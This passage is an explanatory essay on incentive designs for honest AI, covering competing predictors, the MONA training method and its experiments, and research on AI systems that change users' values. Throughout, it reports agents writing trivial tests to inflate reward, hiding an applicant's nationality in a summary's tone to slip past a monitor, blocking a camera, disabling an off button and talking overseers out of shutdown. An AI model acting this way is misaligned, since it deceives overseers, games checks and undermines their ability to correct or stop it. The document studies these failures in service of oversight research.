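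If both predictors are honest, the principal takes A and each predictor's expected score is 0. If one forecasts 0.05 for A and the other honestly forecasts 0.6, the principal still takes A, and the dishonest predictor has an expected loss of 0.30. If both forecast 0.05 for A, the principal takes B and each has an expected score of 0, but either could gain an expected 0.30 by switching to the honest forecast for A. If one forecasts 0.9 for B and the other is honest, the principal takes B, and the honest predictor gains an expected 0.64 at the other's expense.

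Hudson proves the general result for two or more predictors and any symmetric, strictly proper scoring rule. Honest forecasting by everyone is an equilibrium, so no predictor can gain by changing only its own forecasts. In every equilibrium, the principal gets the best action and the forecasts for it are honest. Hudson also proves that, among symmetric rules, only zero-sum ones of this form can achieve this, and concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident.

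The guarantee is weaker for actions nobody takes, because a predictor faces no penalty for a small misreport about one of them. A large misreport is riskier because a rival can exploit it. If B's true chance were 0.5 and one predictor forecast 0, its rival could forecast 0.61, get B taken and expect to gain about 0.24. A principal who chooses at random among a few acceptable actions can obtain honest forecasts for all of them without ever risking a catastrophic action.

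A principal may be reluctant to believe the more optimistic of two conflicting forecasts. Hudson shows that with two predictors, the principal can average the forecasts instead, if the principal's preferences meet a standard condition. With three or more, a single honest predictor may be unable to outweigh the others, so the proof requires predictors that can cooperate. The principal also has to describe the actions in enough detail, because a predictor asked only about restaurants can still influence a diner's choice of dish. Hudson also shows that repeatedly comparing two halves of a list of actions finds the best one, with about ten comparisons needed for a thousand actions.

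Hudson tested the idea in a small simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and training allowed the predictors to benefit from their influence on the principal's choice. Without competition, they became the most accurate about whichever action the principal took. Their accuracy across all actions rose, then fell sharply, and the principal's utility levelled off. With competition, both kinds of accuracy improved and the principal's utility kept rising.

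In a second experiment, Hudson started with predictors that had already learned to manipulate the choice. Competition between two slightly different forecasts from one model reduced the manipulation faster than training that ignored the forecasts' effect on the choice. These results show that the incentive works in a setting built to test it, but not how well competition would work with real events, where a predictor can influence much more than a choice from a list.

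### When one predictor knows more

Hudson's proofs assume that all the predictors know the true probabilities. Suppose instead that there are two predictors. Both know that action A succeeds with probability 0.6, but only the first knows that action B succeeds with probability 0.5. The second believes B's probability is 0.1 and reports that. If the first reports honestly, the principal chooses A and both predictors have an expected score of 0. If the first reports 0.61 for B, the principal chooses B, and the first predictor's expected score is $0.4^2-0.11^2\approx 0.15$. Its private knowledge therefore gives it a reason to steer the principal towards the worse action.

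Hudson leaves the theory of this case to future work and considers it less worrying when both forecasts come from the same model. The two forecasts in the experiments differed slightly because random parts of the network were inactive each time, but neither predictor had important information that the other lacked.

Competition also affects the predictors' incentive to stay switched on. Hudson proves that each predictor's expected score in equilibrium is 0. If a predictor also scored 0 when switched off, it would lose nothing by being shut down, whereas one that scored up to 1 for every forecast would lose all its future scores. But a predictor that has more information than its rivals could expect to keep outscoring them, which would again give it an incentive to stay on.

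### A human forecast as the reward

Human overseers can also supply the forecast, and they need no payment for accuracy if they already care about the result. In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe a training method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, that rewards an agent for an overseer's judgement of where each action will lead. Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA choose action $a_i$ in state $s_i$ to maximise, respectively,

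$$E\Big[\sum_{j\ge i}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\Big]\quad\text{and}\quad r^I(s_i,a_i)+r^A(s_i,a_i).$$

The ordinary agent sums all its later rewards, discounted by $\gamma$. The MONA agent counts only the immediate reward $r^I$ and the approval $r^A$, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The MONA agent can still do work whose benefits come much later, but only if the overseer can see in advance why each step is worthwhile.

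The method targets schemes that take at least two steps to obtain an undeserved reward. Suppose an agent submits a plan on each of two days and receives an approval score of 50 for each honest plan. It could instead spend the first day giving the overseer a misleading briefing, which earns 10 but raises the next day's approval to 100. An ordinary agent gives the briefing because it raises the two-day total from 100 to 110. On the first day, a MONA agent considers only that day's approval, so it submits the plan for 50 instead of giving the briefing for 10.

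Farquhar and colleagues express the result with the causal diagrams that Everitt and colleagues used to study reward tampering. A MONA agent has an incentive to influence its present state, immediate reward and approval, but not any later state or reward. An ordinary agent has an incentive to influence later states and rewards too.

### Tests, loans and a camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three environments, with the same rewards for both. The first two used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model. In one, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests from 0 to 1 for correctness but ignored how much of the problem they covered. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that poor code could pass. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on tests it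 had not written. The model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward but wrote better code. The comparison used ten training runs for each method.

In the second environment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. The correct decision matched the applicant's nationality every time and the sign of the applicant's cash flow 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Both models avoided mentioning it almost completely, with average penalties below 0.002 out of 1. The ordinary model still made better decisions than it could have without knowing the nationality.

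The ordinary model had learned to convey the answer covertly through its tone. For a Welsh teacher with an income of \$61,468 and expenses of \$61,113, it wrote favourably about the applicant's finances. For an English applicant with identical figures, it warned that the small margin needed careful consideration. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply and the MONA model's did not. They also ran a version in which they had mistakenly reversed the monitor's reward, so that it favoured mentioning nationality, and the ordinary model still hid the nationality. They think this is because the model already tended not to mention nationality before training, so the experiment is better evidence about coordination between steps than about pressure from monitors.

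The third environment was a small grid in which an agent pushed boxes into a hole. Each box earned a reward of 1 and each step lost 0.01. A camera ended the game when it detected a box entering the hole, so the designers intended the agent to deliver only one. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera and delivered two, while a MONA agent delivered one. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the approval, the agent needed to plan further ahead to do the task, but it still worked well without blocking the camera over a range of planning lengths.

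In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) checked the original data for neural networks trained on this grid. The ordinary agent blocked the camera in 91.5 per cent of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7 per cent. The MONA agent never blocked the camera and behaved as intended in 99.9 per cent.

Heath then replaced the exact approval with approval learned from examples, which is closer to what a real overseer could provide. The best of these agents never blocked the camera either, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9 per cent of cases. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and Heath ran most settings only once. Heath cautions that an agent that fails at almost everything has little chance to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

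### What the overseer may look at

MONA loses its protection if approval depends on what the agent's actions achieve. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading the rewritten application. The agent learned to convey nationality to the copy through the tone of its summary. The copy then completed the scheme, so the agent no longer needed to cooperate with its later self.

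They rank possible sources of approval by how much these depend on results. The safest and most restrictive is an overseer who predicts how useful the action would be if the overseer did the rest of the work. They expect it will often be better for the overseer to predict the action's value if the agent does the rest, without observing what the agent does next. At the other extreme, the overseer waits for the final result and rewards the agent accordingly, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

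Delegating the forecast to a better predictor is risky because an accurate forecast of the wrong quantity can lead the overseer to reward a scheme they would have rejected. If the overseer of the loan task consulted a prediction market, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it was good.

This advice conflicts with the hindsight ratings that Liang, Hu and colleagues used to stop their shopping assistant from misleading customers. Farquhar and colleagues see the assistant's flattery as a one-step problem and would rather help the overseer judge better. A rater with hindsight catches false claims about a television, but also rewards any multi-step scheme whose results look good. Which risk matters more depends on whether the agent can arrange what the rater will see.

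Relying on foresight limits what the agent can learn. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a winning move that experts at first took for a mistake, and Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could have taught it that move. They prove that a perfect overseer would lead MONA to the best possible policy. If the overseer instead reports how well an expert would do from each position, the agent does at least as well as the expert. But an agent trained in the ordinary way will usually earn more of the measured reward. In 2025 they advised against using MONA for then-current systems, because those systems could still do only limited harm.

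### Persuasion in one step

MONA does not prevent tricks that work immediately. If a misleading paragraph raises a plan's approval from 50 to 80, the agent includes it. In the programming task, the model could write code that recognised each test and printed the expected answer. Letting the agent explain its actions may help an honest overseer, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that it also makes one-step tricks more likely. They advise designers to keep each step small enough to evaluate, which may severely limit a very capable agent.

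None of the three environments had an off button, but MONA's effect on shutdown follows from its objective. Since the agent ignores later rewards, losing later work does not reduce the reward it optimizes. The danger comes from the approval. In the earlier example, the task is worth 100, there is an even chance of shutdown, and the button takes 10 to disable.

| How the overseer judges disabling the button | Approval for leaving it | Approval for disabling it |
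|---|---|---|
| Sees the effect and counts only the finished task | 50 | 90 |
| Does not notice that the button will stop working | 50 | 40 |
| Sees the effect and deducts 60 for lost control | 50 | 30 |

In the first row, as in the earlier case, the forecast allows for shutdown, so it rewards disabling the button. The overseer therefore has to consider everything people want, including the ability to stop the agent. The second row shows MONA's main advantage. An ordinary agent can gain by secretly disabling the button because it will finish more work, but a MONA agent gets no credit for a benefit the overseer doesn't foresee. The MONA agent has reason to disable the button only if the overseer approves, though it might win that approval with a misleading argument that the button is dangerous.

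Farquhar and colleagues also point out that removing an incentive does not guarantee good behaviour. Any goals a model acquired before this training could still lead it to plan across many steps. An agent can also carry out a long scheme by accident if each step happens to look good by itself.

### Judgements the agent can change

An agent can also change what the overseer values. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first showing at −100, but it makes him a believer, and he rates each later one at 100. Showing them at every step therefore earns a total of −100 over one step, 0 over two and 100 over three. If doing nothing earns 0, a system that plans three or more steps ahead will convert him, while one that plans only one step ahead will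 not.

The result also depends on when Bob gives his rating. If he rates the first step after it has changed him, he gives it 100, and even a system that plans only one step ahead will convert him. Overseers therefore need to judge an action before it can affect them. Carroll and colleagues argue that standard training on human feedback resembles rating the step afterwards, because people compare a model's answers after reading them, when the answers may already have flattered or misled them.

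Looking only one step ahead can even cause harm that a longer view would prevent. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets more clicks today but makes users trust later recommendations less. A system that counts only the next click recommends it anyway. MONA could avoid this if the overseer predicted the loss of trust, but a reward based only on clicks includes no such prediction.

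An agent can also influence a person's willingness to press an off button. If it gradually persuades its overseer that shutdown is never necessary, the button still works but the overseer won't use it. MONA removes the reward for starting this kind of gradual persuasion, unless each step also earns approval on its own.

Designers might instead judge outcomes by the person's original values. That would protect Bob if he began as a sceptic, but if he began as a believer, the system would keep him one and pull him back if he changed his mind. This approach can also reward the system for causing a change that the person will regret. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that follows his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

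Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful. Their most cautious proposal allows a policy only if every version of the person the system could bring about would find it at least as good as the system doing nothing. The sceptical version of Bob rejects any conspiracy theories, so the system can do nothing for him.
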